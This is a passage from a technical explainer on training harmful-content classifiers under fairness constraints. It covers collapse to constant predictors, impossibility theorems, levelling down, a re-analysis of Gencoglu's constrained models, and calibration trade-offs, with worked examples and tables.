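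The switching method had the smallest difference in average loss, but its error rates were further apart than those of the unconstrained model. It was also sensitive to its settings. With automatically adjusted step sizes, it never broke the limit on the validation data, but the loss fell only from about 0.70 to 0.68. Smaller steps on the constraint brought the loss down to 0.47, but the average violation was 0.018, more than three times the tolerance.

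Even the steadier methods did not settle within the limit. Over the last 20 saved models from each of five runs, SSL-ALM's violation on the validation data averaged 0.007, with a standard deviation of 0.009. Both figures exceed the tolerance of 0.005.

A second experiment divided people in Virginia into five groups by marital status and set a tolerance of 0.05. The unconstrained model exceeded the tolerance for three groups, while the constrained methods stayed within it. On the validation data, SSL-ALM had almost no violations and a loss of 0.53 to 0.54, depending on its settings, compared with 0.43 without constraints. A fixed penalty did slightly better, with a loss of 0.51 and a violation of 0.001, but Kliachkin and colleagues had to try several weights to find the one that achieved this. At a somewhat lower weight, the violation was 0.030.

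These tasks are easier than Gencoglu's in an important respect, because their constraints apply to average losses and need no surrogate. The networks were also small enough to train on a laptop in about a minute. The results show that damping can work with noisy batches and up to five groups, but not how well it would work for a toxicity classifier whose smallest group has a few hundred hateful posts.

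## Why can training end in a classifier that gives every post the same answer?

A constant predictor has no gaps in error rates between groups, so it meets any limit a developer sets on those gaps. Only the loss pushes training towards a model that can tell harmful posts from harmless ones. When that push is too weak, training can collapse, meaning that it ends in a constant predictor or something nearly as uninformative. There may be no classifier with equal error rates that is more accurate on the data than a constant one. The developer may have required several kinds of equality that only an uninformative classifier can provide at once. The penalty for unfairness may also come to outweigh the loss during training.

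### Why collapse costs little when harm is rare

A classifier that flags nothing can look accurate, because its accuracy is one minus the base rate. Chen, Wang and Kolar (2020), in *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints*, warn that optimising accuracy alone when one class is rare can produce a model that always outputs the majority class, so training can fail this way even without a fairness constraint.

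Flagging posts raises accuracy only if more than half of the flags are correct, which is hard to achieve on a live platform. In *HateDay*, 0.3% of the Indonesian tweets were hateful. Given 100,000 such tweets, a classifier with an FPR of 1% and an FNR of 25% would miss 75 of the 300 hateful ones and wrongly flag 997 others. That is 1,072 mistakes, compared with 300 for a classifier that flags nothing.

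Training minimises cross-entropy rather than the number of mistakes, but the rarity of harm has a similar effect. The best constant score is the base rate, and the last column of the table gives its average cross-entropy, calculated from the base rates given earlier. A perfect classifier has a cross-entropy of zero, so no classifier can improve on the constant score by more than this amount.

| Posts | Base rate | Accuracy of always answering "harmless" | Cross-entropy of the best constant score |
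|---|---|---|---|
| Gencoglu's tweets in five languages | 24.6% | 75.4% | 0.558 |
| Gencoglu's news comments | 11.4% | 88.6% | 0.355 |
| Gencoglu's Gab posts | 8.0% | 92.0% | 0.279 |
| Random tweets, *HateDay* average | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.042 |

The fairness penalty does not shrink in the same way, because an FNR is a share of the harmful posts, however few there are. With a multiplier of 1, closing a 15-point gap in the FNR lowers the training objective by 0.15 in every row of the table, and a constant predictor closes the gap completely. On the random tweets, detecting nothing adds at most 0.042 to the loss, so collapse lowers the objective overall. On the five-language tweets it could add up to 0.558, so a good detector would have a lower objective than a constant predictor.

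Other measures of performance make collapse easier to notice. Chen and colleagues mention the G-mean, the square root of the product of recall and the share of harmless posts not flagged, which is zero for any classifier that gives every post the same answer. The F1 score, which Gencoglu used to choose his final model, is zero for a model that flags nothing but 0.39 for one that flags every tweet in his data, so it guards against only the first kind of collapse.

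### When no fair classifier beats a constant one

In *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021), Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues prove that a classifier that gives every post the same answer can be the correct solution to the problem the developer set. Whenever the input can take at least two values, there are data for which no classifier with equal opportunity is more accurate than the best constant classifier. This holds even if the classifier knows each case's group and may decide some cases at random. Unlike earlier theorems of this kind, theirs does not require the training method to protect privacy.

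One of their examples is small enough to check by hand. It is abstract, but it can be restated as 160 posts from two groups, C and D. Each group contains two kinds of post that the classifier can tell apart.

| Kind of post | Posts | Harmful | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group C, ambiguous | 60 | 27 | 45% |
| Group C, other | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Group D, first kind | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Group D, second kind | 40 | 32 | 80% |

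The most accurate classifier flags every kind of post that is more likely harmful than not, which is everything except the ambiguous posts in group C. It classifies 110 of the 160 posts correctly, or 68.75%. But it finds all 62 harmful posts in group D and only 15 of the 42 in group C, so recall differs by 64 percentage points. A classifier that flags every post has a recall of 100% in both groups and classifies 104 posts correctly, or 65%.

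No compromise between the two has both equal recall and an accuracy above 65%. A classifier that flags everything except the ambiguous posts in group C gets 6 more answers right than one that flags everything, since 33 of those posts are harmless and 27 are harmful. But it misses 64% of the harmful posts in group C, so for equal recall it must also miss 64% of those in group D, which is about 40 posts. Every kind of post in group D is at least 75% harmful, so leaving up enough posts to miss 40 harmful ones loses about 27 correct answers. Leaving up only some of the ambiguous posts shrinks both the gain and the loss, but the loss is still more than four times the gain.

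Moderators are more likely to face the reverse of this example, in which most posts are harmless and the FPR has to be equal. Pinzón and colleagues note that the same analysis applies. If "harmful" and "harmless" are swapped in the table, 55% of the ambiguous posts in group C are harmful, compared with at most 25% of any other kind. The most accurate classifier flags only those ambiguous posts, which gives an FPR of 64% in group C and zero in group D. To equalise the two rates while still flagging those posts, it would have to flag posts in group D that are probably harmless, and that would be less accurate than flagging nothing.

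The result holds only when the input does not fully determine the label. If the text and the group always determined whether a post was harmful, the best classifier would make no mistakes and would therefore satisfy equal opportunity. They do not always determine toxicity labels, as reclaimed slurs show. But the theorem shows only that data that produce this result can exist, and Pinzón and colleagues did not look for them in real datasets.

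They also give a condition that rules out this kind of collapse. If each group has some posts that are probably harmful and some that are probably harmless, a classifier with equal opportunity can be more accurate than any constant classifier. Suppose the most accurate constant classifier flags nothing. A classifier can instead flag a small random share of the probably harmful posts in each group, choosing the shares so that recall is equal. Each flag is more likely right than wrong, so accuracy goes up. Groups A and B in the invented example used throughout meet the condition, since both contain posts scoring 0.8 and posts scoring 0.1. A group whose abuse is rare and subtle might not meet it, if the text never makes harm more likely than not.

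The condition covers only equal opportunity, and a classifier that must equalise both error rates can collapse even when it holds. Compared with flagging nothing, a classifier gains one correct answer for every harmful post it finds and loses one for every harmless post it flags. If recall and FPR are the same in every group, accuracy therefore improves only if

recall / FPR > harmless posts / harmful posts.

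For Gencoglu's Gab posts, the right-hand side is 92/8, or 11.5. Among the posts about race, 53.7% were hateful, so by Chouldechova's equation a ratio of 11.5 corresponds to a precision of 93% on those posts. A classifier with exactly equal error rates would therefore be more accurate than one that flagged nothing only if more than 93% of its flags on posts about race were correct. For his Spanish tweets, the corresponding precision is 67%, which is much easier to reach. Gencoglu's tolerances allowed some difference in error rates, so these figures describe the limit that a developer approaches by tightening the tolerances.

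A model that has collapsed in this way flags nothing but may still rank abusive posts above harmless ones. Constraints at a threshold require only that the flags be the same, so the scores can vary as long as they all stay on one side of the threshold.

### Equal flagging rates on top of equal error rates

A site might also want to flag the same share of posts in every group, so that no community loses a larger share of its posts than another. Researchers call this demographic parity. A classifier can satisfy either demographic parity or error-rate balance and still detect harmful posts, but Matsui Smola and Smola prove that satisfying both leaves it with no predictive signal when base rates differ between groups.

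For flags, the proof takes a few lines. In a group with base rate m, the classifier flags a share "recall" of the harmful posts and a share "FPR" of the harmless ones, so

flagging rate = m × recall + (1 − m) × FPR = FPR + m × (recall − FPR).

If two groups have the same recall and the same FPR, subtracting one flagging rate from the other gives

difference in flagging rates = difference in base rates × (recall − FPR).

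Equal flagging rates make the left-hand side zero. The base rates differ, so recall must equal the false positive rate, which means a harmful post is no more likely to be flagged than a harmless one. If the demands apply at every threshold, then by the same argument the scores are unrelated to harm.

A classifier that flags a random tenth of all posts also meets both demands, so the result doesn't have to give every post the same answer. But when most posts are harmless, the most accurate classifier of this kind flags nothing.

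Matsui Smola and Smola extend the result to demands that hold only roughly. In each group,

|recall − FPR| ≤ (gap in flagging rates + larger gap in error rates) / gap in base rates.

The base rates of the Polish and Spanish tweets are 30.7 points apart. If the developer lets flagging rates and error rates each differ by up to five points between the two languages, recall can exceed the FPR by at most 33 points. A classifier that wrongly flags 10% of harmless tweets would then find at most 43% of the hateful ones. The base rates of the news comments mentioning men and women are only 1.3 points apart, so allowances of one point each would not restrict the classifier.

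Their proof that the bound can be reached also shows what partial collapse looks like. Take a classifier with a recall of 75% and an FPR of 10% in both languages. It flags 16% of Polish tweets and 36% of Spanish ones. It can narrow that 20-point gap to five points and keep the error rates equal by leaving up a random three quarters of all tweets, whatever their text. Recall then falls to about 19% and the FPR to 2.5%. A tighter limit on the gap means ignoring the text of more tweets, and at a limit of zero the classifier leaves every tweet up.

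Requiring calibration as well leads to a different failure. A constant score is not calibrated within groups when base rates differ, so training cannot meet the requirements by giving every post the same score. Matsui Smola and Smola show that no score can have the same distribution in both groups and also mean the same thing in both. A developer who requires both properties has set a problem with no solution, and training will keep violating one requirement or the other.

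### When the penalty outweighs the loss

Even when a good solution exists, training can also degenerate because of the surrogate that replaces the error count. Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021) analyse this failure in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*. Suppose group A has the higher FPR. The simplest surrogate, which they call the linear relaxation, takes the average raw output for group A's harmless posts, subtracts the average for group B's, and multiplies the difference by the Lagrange multiplier. Raw outputs can be any number, so the difference can fall far below zero, and every further drop improves the training objective.

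Training can push a word's weight towards minus infinity if the penalty falls faster than the loss rises. Suppose that a word appears in 5% of group A's harmless posts and 1% of group B's, and that harmful posts containing it make up 0.1% of all posts. Each time training lowers the word's weight by 1, the difference between the groups' averages falls by 0.04, so the penalty falls by 0.04 times the multiplier. The loss on harmless posts containing the word also falls, and only the loss on harmful posts containing it rises. Once the scores of those harmful posts are close to zero, each further step adds about 1 to the cross-entropy of each one, or 0.001 to the average over all posts. The objective therefore keeps falling if the multiplier is above 0.001/0.04, or 0.025.

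The degeneracy theorems in the paper generalise this calculation. In a case like this one, the critical multiplier is

(share of all posts that are harmful and contain the word) / (difference between the groups in the share of harmless posts containing it).

If a word is more common in group B, its weight can instead increase without limit, and the numerator becomes the share of all posts that are harmless and contain the word. Every word or learned feature has its own critical multiplier, and the lowest applies to the whole model. The rarity of harm matters again, because a tenfold drop in the number of harmful posts containing the word would cut its critical multiplier to 0.0025.

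In this example, the model becomes certain that every post containing the word is harmless. It may still give different answers to posts without the word, so it is degenerate but not constant. On census data, where the task was to predict income with similar rates of positive predictions for men and women, one such feature was employment in a protective-service occupation. Above the critical multiplier for this feature, about 0.066, the model's predicted probabilities became extremely bad, but accuracy was barely affected because only 4% of the people had such a job.

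A developer may have reason to push the multiplier that high. *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and Von Luxburg, 2020) shows that a model can satisfy a surrogate constraint and still be surprisingly unfair. Closing the real gap may therefore require driving the surrogate well below zero, which takes a larger multiplier. If an algorithm keeps raising the multiplier until the real violation ends, training can pass the critical value without anyone choosing to.

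Bendekgey and Sudderth show that one extreme point can cause this failure in an invented dataset with two features. Without constraints, logistic regression was 89% accurate, and the groups' rates of positive predictions differed by 33 percentage points. The linear relaxation reduced the difference to 3 percentage points and accuracy to 74%. They then added one point to group B with both features equal to 1,000. The unconstrained model already classified it correctly and did not change. With the linear relaxation, accuracy fell to 53%, while the difference between the groups stayed at 3 percentage points. The extreme point made it easy for training to raise group B's average output, which satisfied the surrogate without making the groups' predictions more alike. In their supplement, they report that the same point did no damage when they assigned it to group A.

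Neural networks make the problem worse because they learn their own features and can learn one with a very low critical multiplier. Bendekgey and Sudderth trained a network from scratch to recognise smiles in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, while treating men and women alike. With the linear relaxation, the network degenerated almost immediately, and its average log-likelihood was 1,000 times worse than with other surrogates. Degeneracy was milder on a smaller set of faces and on Yelp reviews. For the reviews, they fine-tuned BERT to predict whether the reviewer had given at least four stars, and inferred the reviewer's gender from the first name. The models for these two tasks had been pretrained on other data, and Bendekgey and Sudderth suspect that this gave some protection. Most toxicity classifiers also start from a pretrained language model, so they may have the same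 protection.

Replacing the linear surrogate reduces the risk or removes it:

- The sigmoid uses the score itself, which stays between 0 and 1, so no post can lower the penalty without limit. In the experiments it was slightly less accurate than the alternatives on large datasets, perhaps because training got stuck in poor solutions.
- The log-sigmoid sum rewrites the gap as group A's wrongly flagged share plus group B's correctly unflagged share, minus 1. It then replaces both shares with smooth functions that never fall below them. The penalty has a floor, and a low enough value guarantees that the real gap is small. The price was less accurate probabilities, perhaps because this surrogate punishes confident outputs.
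- The log-sigmoid difference gives each harmless post the same function as its ordinary loss, so the penalty only reweights posts. Harmless posts in group A count for more and those in group B for less. If the multiplier exceeds the share of the data made up by group B's harmless posts, their weights become negative and training is rewarded for getting them wrong. For a group with 2% of the data, that can happen at a multiplier of 0.02. Bendekgey and Sudderth never saw this surrogate degenerate in practice.

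These guarantees concern the best possible solution, which gradient descent may not find in a neural network.

Some penalties cause the opposite problem and shrink the weights to zero. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the groups' average outputs, overshooting no longer lowers it. But halving every weight halves the difference, and setting all the weights to zero removes it, leaving a model that gives every post the same score. In *Fair and Accurate Regression*, Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024) plotted the training objective for a toy dataset with two features, varying one weight and holding the other at zero. With this penalty, and with another common one based on the hinge, the lowest point was close to the constant model. Their own approximation, which accounts for the loss and the fairness measure together, followed the true objective more closely and kept more of the model's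 accuracy.

### Levelling down

Collapse is the extreme case of what philosophers call levelling down, reaching equality by making the better-off worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, trace levelling down to the usual fairness measures, which require groups to be equal but do not specify at what level. Recall of 10% in both groups satisfies equal recall as well as 90% does. Training then settles on the level that loses the least accuracy, which it reaches by reclassifying the posts the model is least sure about in both groups. Recall rises in the group where it was low and falls in the group where it was high.

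In the invented example, the random thresholds described earlier equalise both error rates, but the site would miss 84 more harmful posts in group A and find only about 3 more in group B. It would also wrongly flag 21 fewer posts in group A and about 29 more in group B. A report that gave only the gaps between the groups' error rates would show that they had fallen to zero and omit these changes.

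Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on income and credit data. The code achieved parity partly by improving results for the disadvantaged group and partly by worsening them for the other. They argue that worsening a group's results is rarely justified in practice, especially when it benefits no one else. They imagine a cancer-screening system in which doctors have already improved detection for Black patients as far as they can without an unacceptable loss of accuracy. Closing the remaining gap would mean missing cancers in white patients.

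Sometimes a fairness constraint benefits no group. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) compared fairness methods on CelebA, averaging the results over 13 attributes that a network had to recognise. The existing methods narrowed the gaps between men and women but lowered accuracy for both. The researchers' explanation is that large networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so error rates on those data are near zero in every group and a constraint has nothing to correct. The gaps appear only on new pictures. Anything that makes the network generally worse can narrow them, since a random or constant classifier has no gaps. A language model fine-tuned on comments with a single label each could have the same problem if it memorised them.

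Zietlow and colleagues had more success by generating extra training pictures for whichever group was doing worst on held-out data. With four groups, defined by gender and by whether the person had the attribute in question, accuracy in the worst group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. The gap in recall between men and women fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points. In a smaller test with two groups, the recall gap widened from 23.2 to 25.0 points even though the worst group's accuracy rose slightly, from 85.7% to 85.9%.

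Several papers propose ruling out levelling down in advance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025) requires that no group's loss be higher than under ordinary training. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) uses a similar condition to prevent what it calls a "race to the bottom".

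When harm is rare, a classifier that gives every post the same answer can meet the condition if the condition protects each group's overall error rate. Replacing the Indonesian classifier described above with one that flags nothing would cut mistakes from 1,072 to 300 per 100,000 tweets, which would count as an improvement for that group. Protecting recall and the FPR separately would rule out such a classifier, but it could also make equality impossible. In the invented example, both groups would need an FPR of at most 2.7% and an FNR of at most 20%, and no thresholds on the existing scores can achieve that.

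## What happened when harm detectors were trained under fairness constraints?

Gencoglu trained one constrained model on each of four datasets, with one pair of tolerances for each, and reported none of the oscillation or collapse he had warned about. His warning is therefore hypothetical. The constraints seem to have made the models both fairer and better, but the constrained models also flagged far fewer posts, which complicates the comparison.

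### Four datasets, two models each

Gencoglu used a multilingual version of DistilBERT to turn each post into a list of numbers, and trained a small three-layer network to classify the lists. He trained the network twice on each dataset with the same data and settings, once with ordinary cross-entropy and once under fairness constraints. He set aside 15% of the posts for choosing the final model and another 15% for testing it.

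He measured unfairness with two sums. The false negative equality difference (FNED) is the sum of the absolute differences between each group's FNR and the overall FNR, and the false positive equality difference (FPED) is the same sum for the FPR. He called the two together the total bias. His main measure of detection was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect classifier, about 0 for one that guesses, and 0 for one that always predicts the same class, however rare harm is.

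| Dataset and groups | Posts | FNR and FPR tolerances, in points | Total bias | Fall in total bias | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News comments, by gender mentioned | 403,957 | 2 and 3 | 0.147 → 0.031 | 78.7% | 0.46 → 0.49 |
| Tweets, by language | 107,441 | 15 and 10 | 1.781 → 1.579 | 11.3% | 0.65 → 0.66 |
| Wikipedia comments, by date | 77,972 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.018 → 0.001 | 94.9% | 0.71 → 0.81 |
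| Gab posts, by basis of the hate | 27,665 | 10 and 15 | 1.203 → 0.872 | 27.5% | 0.41 → 0.42 |

Total bias fell and MCC rose on all four datasets. MCC also rose for 10 of the 12 groups; the exceptions were English tweets and Gab posts about nationality. Gencoglu concluded that constraints can reduce bias without harming detection. He suggested that the constraints may have improved detection by acting as regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting the quirks of its training data.

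### Fairer flags or fewer flags

Recall fell on every dataset. The next table shows what else changed. Its FPRs and accuracies were calculated from Gencoglu's reported precision and recall and his counts of the test posts that each model classified correctly.

| Dataset | Recall | Overall FPR | FPED | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | 75% → 49% | 15% → 4% | 0.116 → 0.031 | 83.7% → 90.2% | 88.6% |
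| Tweets | 79% → 70% | 11% → 6% | 0.488 → 0.263 | 86.5% → 87.8% | 75.4% |
| Wikipedia comments | 82% → 78% | 8% → 2% | 0.004 → 0.000 | 89.8% → 93.8% | 79.2% |
| Gab posts | 65% → 48% | 11% → 5% | 0.968 → 0.644 | 87.7% → 91.7% | 92.0% |

On the news comments, the constrained model missed about 1,800 more toxic comments than the unconstrained one and wrongly flagged about 5,750 fewer harmless ones. That made it more accurate than the unconstrained model, but a predictor that flagged nothing would have been too. On the Gab posts, a predictor that flagged nothing would have been slightly more accurate than either model.

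The unconstrained models were easy to improve on because they flagged too much. Only 39% of the news comments and 34% of the Gab posts that they flagged were harmful. A calibrated classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags only posts that are more likely than not to be harmful, so its precision is at least 50%. So either these two models gave posts scores that were too high, or Gencoglu used a lower threshold. His paper does not state the threshold. In either case, raising it would probably have improved accuracy without any constraints.

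The constrained models behaved much as if he had done that. On the news comments, the constrained and unconstrained models disagreed 7,737 times about whether to flag a comment, and the unconstrained model flagged about 7,550 more comments in total, so the constrained model flagged only about 100 that the other left up. On Gab, they disagreed about 279 posts, and the unconstrained model alone flagged nearly all of them. The constrained models for tweets and Wikipedia comments differed more from their unconstrained counterparts, and each flagged roughly 200 posts that its counterpart did not.

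Flagging less also shrinks the FPED automatically. If a site ignored a random half of its flags, every group's FPR would halve, and so would the gaps between them. On the news comments, the overall FPR fell by 71% and the FPED by 73%, so the gaps stayed almost the same size relative to the overall rate. On Gab, the FPR fell by 55% but the FPED by only 33%, so the gaps grew relative to the overall rate. Gencoglu noticed that the constraints tended to lower the FPR while raising the FNR, and pointed out that rates close to zero have less room to differ. He could not explain why the constraints had the same effect on the two datasets where most of the bias came from misses.

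A fairer comparison would raise the unconstrained model's threshold until both models flagged equally many posts, and then measure the gaps. Another option is to report the AUC, the probability that a random harmful post scores higher than a random harmless one, because it does not depend on the threshold. Gencoglu left it out, saying it can mislead when one class is rare. *FYC* (2026) reports the AUC for four detectors of faked images that were fine-tuned to reduce gaps in their FPRs. Overall FPR fell by 78% to 92% and the measured gaps in error rates fell by 38% to 70%, so fewer flags may again explain much of the narrowing of the gaps. But the AUC rose for all four detectors, which raising the threshold could not have caused.

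Gaps between groups can also look small in models that barely distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) used existing results from 56 language models that had judged whether each of 2,000 news comments was toxic. Half the comments mentioned Black people and half mentioned white people. The shares of each half that OPT-66B, an older model, called toxic differed by only 0.2 points. But its accuracy was 29.5%, and 29.4% of the comments were toxic, so it had probably answered "toxic" nearly every time. A more accurate model, at 59.7%, had a gap of 7.4 points.

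### Gaps too small to measure

The 94.9% fall in bias on the Wikipedia comments is the largest of the four and the least informative. The groups were comments from 2001 to 2014 and comments from 2015 and 2016, and only about 140 harmful comments in the test set came from the later years. One more missed comment would change the recent group's FNR by 0.7 points, and the standard error of that FNR is about three points. The FNED was only 1.3 points before Gencoglu added constraints and 0.1 points afterwards.

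MCC improved more on this dataset than on any other, though there may have been no real gap to close. Gencoglu attributes the improvement to regularisation, which is plausible here. With a tolerance of half a point, chance alone would push almost every training batch over the limit, as calculated earlier, so the penalty would have stayed active throughout training even if the model treated old and new comments alike. But he reported only one run of each model, and Baldini and colleagues found that a different random starting point can change a model's fairness considerably.

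Chance could also explain the FNED of 0.031 on the news comments. The test set contains about 1,000 toxic comments mentioning men and 1,100 mentioning women, and a model that treated the two groups identically would typically still have an FNED of about 0.02. The FPED of 0.116 is too large to be due to chance.

A real gap in FPRs can arise without the model reacting to the identity itself, because people write different things about different groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested for this by swapping the identity within otherwise identical sentences. Gaps in FPRs generally shrank towards zero, while gaps in misses persisted. GLM's excess FPR for statements about Black people, for example, shrank to 3.6 points (confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). Gencoglu did not run this test, so his FPED may partly measure differences between the comments themselves.

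### Limits that the finished models broke

The tweets had by far the largest gaps, and the constraints helped least there. The FNED rose slightly, from 1.293 to 1.316. It could not have exceeded 0.75 if all five languages had stayed within the 15-point tolerance, so the constrained model exceeded the limit on the test set. The Gab model did too, since its FPED was 0.644 and the maximum for three groups within a 15-point tolerance is 0.45. Gencoglu acknowledged that several groups in both experiments fell outside the limits.

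Most of the tweets were in English. The constrained model had an MCC of 0.71 for English and between 0.30 and 0.34 for the other four languages. The score for Portuguese improved most, from 0.23 to 0.34, but the test set had only about 59 hateful Portuguese tweets. Gencoglu suspected that constraints are easier to meet with two groups than with five.

He did not report error rates on the training data, so the model may have broken the limits there too, or it may have met them there and broken them only on new tweets. Experiments with images show how the second kind of failure happens.

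### Fairness that does not carry over to new data

In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained a large network to detect five conditions in chest X-rays. They added fairness penalties and compared AUC for men and women. Without a penalty, the average AUC gap was 0.002 on the training data, because the network fitted those X-rays well for both sexes, and 0.047 on the test data. With a penalty for unequal error rates, the training gap was still 0.002, but the test gap rose to 0.087. When they applied the penalty to held-out X-rays, the test gap was 0.091.

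The test set had only 234 X-rays, so the evidence that the penalties made the model less fair is weaker than these figures suggest. On the validation set, which had about 45,000, the gap was 0.007 both with and without the error-rate penalty. Penalizing unequal average losses instead reduced the test gap to 0.028. But for the condition where the gap between men and women shrank most, the gaps between age groups widened.

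Their face recognition experiment used a larger test set of 9,177 pictures. The researchers made training more demanding for women's faces, which pushed the network to separate them more clearly. The gap in accuracy between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points on new pictures of people the network had seen in training. On pictures of people it had never seen, the gap grew from 4.2 to 8.1 points, mainly because accuracy for women fell from 90.7% to 85.7%.

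*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) studies why MinDiff, which penalises differences between groups' score distributions, stops working in large networks. Its explanation resembles that of Zietlow and colleagues. A network that has memorised its training data has no gaps between groups left to correct on that data, so the penalty falls to about zero and no longer affects training. The same would happen to a Lagrange multiplier.

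Veldanda and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in the CelebA photographs. Only 6% of the blond people were men, and the networks missed blond men much more often than blond women. With MinDiff at its highest weight, the gap in false negative rates fell from 48.8 to 37.1 points in a small network. In the largest network, it went from 42.5 to 41.6 points, a change within the margin of error.

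Keeping the large network from memorising its training data made MinDiff useful again. One method, early stopping, ends training when the loss on held-out data starts to rise. Another, flooding, reverses the direction of training whenever the loss drops below a chosen level. To compare results, the researchers set separate thresholds for men and women that kept the FNR gap to at most ten points, then measured the resulting error rate.

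| Training of the largest network | Error rate with an FNR gap of at most 10 points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.76% |
| MinDiff | 6.07% |
| MinDiff with early stopping | 4.70% |
| MinDiff with flooding | 4.67% |

Early stopping worked only when it was based on the ordinary loss. When it was based on the sum of that loss and the MinDiff penalty, the error rate was 6.80%. MinDiff itself seems to have helped, since with early stopping the error rate fell from 5.45% to 4.70% as the penalty's weight rose from 0.5 to 1.5. Flooding helped much less on a second dataset, of birds, so developers may have to try several methods.

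Text classifiers are less exposed to this problem if developers train only a small part of the network. In *Fairly Accurate*, Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained only the final layer of BERT to detect hateful or offensive tweets. They compared tweets in African American English with tweets in standard American English, using software to infer the dialect. Training for equal accuracy narrowed the gap in false positive rates between the dialects from 7.1 to 0.2 points on the training data and from 8.6 to 1.5 points on the test data. Most of the improvement carried over to the test data, but the test tweets came from the same collection as the training tweets, and only about 60 of them were harmless tweets in African American English.

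### How much accuracy equal treatment costs

To avoid training a new model for every possible strength of the fairness penalty, Kovatchev and colleagues trained a second network that generates the classifier's weights for any balance between accuracy and fairness. Its objective is

α × loss + (1 − α) × fairness loss,

where α is 1 for accuracy alone and 0 for fairness alone. A site can then look at the whole range of results before choosing. According to the appendix of a later version of the work, Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, obtaining five models took about 260 minutes this way, compared with 500 for five separate runs.

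In the 2022 experiments, moving partway towards fairness removed most of the gap in accuracy between the dialects, with little loss of overall accuracy. BERT was 92.0% accurate at α = 1, with a gap of 6.1 points. At α = 0.5, accuracy was 91.8% and the gap was 1.8 points. Moving to α = 0 lowered accuracy to 91.5% and narrowed the gap by only another 1.7 points. The fairness loss is zero whenever the two groups' losses are equal, however large they are, so optimising it alone, as at α = 0, could have produced a useless model. Training may have avoided this because it started from weights that already maximised accuracy.

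The 2025 version calls this fairness loss Group Accuracy Parity (GAP). It is the squared difference between the groups' cross-entropy losses, after weighting harmful and harmless posts to correct for their different frequencies. The researchers compared GAP with two other methods, CLA and ADV, on the tweets and on news comments about men and women. CLA compares the groups' losses separately for harmful and harmless posts. ADV trains the classifier against a second network that is trained to identify the group. The table gives Gupta and colleagues' averages over five runs of BERT. The last row follows from the number of posts with each label.

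| Training | Tweets, accuracy | Tweets, gap between dialects | News comments, accuracy | News comments, gap between genders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.8% | 5.9 | 84.7% | 3.9 |
| GAP | 87.3% | 0.1 | 84.4% | 0.3 |
| CLA | 87.6% | 1.0 | 84.4% | 1.8 |
| ADV | 86.3% | 2.4 | 83.6% | 1.3 |
| Always the more common label | 83.2% | 21.2 | 85.7% | 1.3 |

GAP nearly eliminated both gaps with a small loss of accuracy. On the tweets, it did so partly by lowering accuracy for standard American English, which fell by 3.0 points, while accuracy for African American English rose by 2.8 points. On the news comments, none of the models was as accurate as a predictor that labelled every comment "harmless". A constant predictor always has equal error rates across groups, but not necessarily equal accuracy. On the tweets, where "toxic" is the more common label, a predictor that labelled every tweet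 "toxic" would have an accuracy in each group equal to that group's base rate, so the accuracy gap would equal the gap in base rates.

Neither these measurements nor Gencoglu's cover calibration. In Surana's experiments, reweighting and Group DRO made calibration worse. Changing the training data can also make a model fairer on some posts and less fair on others. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that training on copies of posts with different group names made models treat groups more alike in harmless posts but less alike in toxic ones.

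Training for equal accuracy can also harm the group it is meant to help. Annotators had labelled 8,725 of the 9,027 tweets in African American English as toxic (97%), compared with 75% of those in standard American English. In the 2022 experiments, training for equal accuracy gave BERT about 60 more correct answers on the roughly 1,800 test tweets in African American English. Only about three of these came from the fall in the FPR. The rest were tweets labelled toxic that the model had not flagged before, so it now flagged more tweets in this dialect. If annotators mistook friendly uses of the dialect for abuse, as Sap and colleagues' research suggests they often do, some of the additional flags would silence people who had done nothing wrong. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the risk of biased labels in this dataset but did not try to correct them.

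## Which partial combinations of calibration and equal error rates are possible?

A developer who cannot have both calibration and equal error rates has four partial options. The first keeps calibration and equalises one error rate. The second equalises both error rates for the flags, but not for the scores behind them. The third, multicalibration, extends calibration to many more groups but leaves the error rates unequal. The fourth allows small gaps in calibration and in both error rates. All four can start from an already trained classifier.

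### Calibration with one equal error rate

Pleiss and colleagues keep calibration and equalise one generalised error rate, such as the FNR. They assume that each group has a calibrated classifier and that nobody can improve the one for the worse-served group. The gap can then close only if the classifier for the better-served group gets worse. They therefore replace the scores of a random share α of that group's posts with the group's base rate.

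The scores stay calibrated. The posts that lose their scores are a random sample of the group, so the share of them that are harmful is the base rate, which is also their new score. The group's new error rate lies between its old one and that of a constant score:

new error rate = (1 − α) × old error rate + α × constant score's error rate.

To match the worse-served group, the share has to be

α = (worse group's rate − better group's rate) / (constant score's rate − better group's rate).

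In the invented example, the generalised FNR is 0.34 in group A and 0.55 in group B. Giving every post in group A a constant score of 0.33 would raise its generalised FNR to 0.67. To match group B's rate, 0.21/0.33, or 64%, of group A's posts would therefore have to get that score whatever their text. The generalised FPR in group A would rise from 0.17 to 0.275, while group B's would stay at 0.12, so the gap in generalised FPR would triple.

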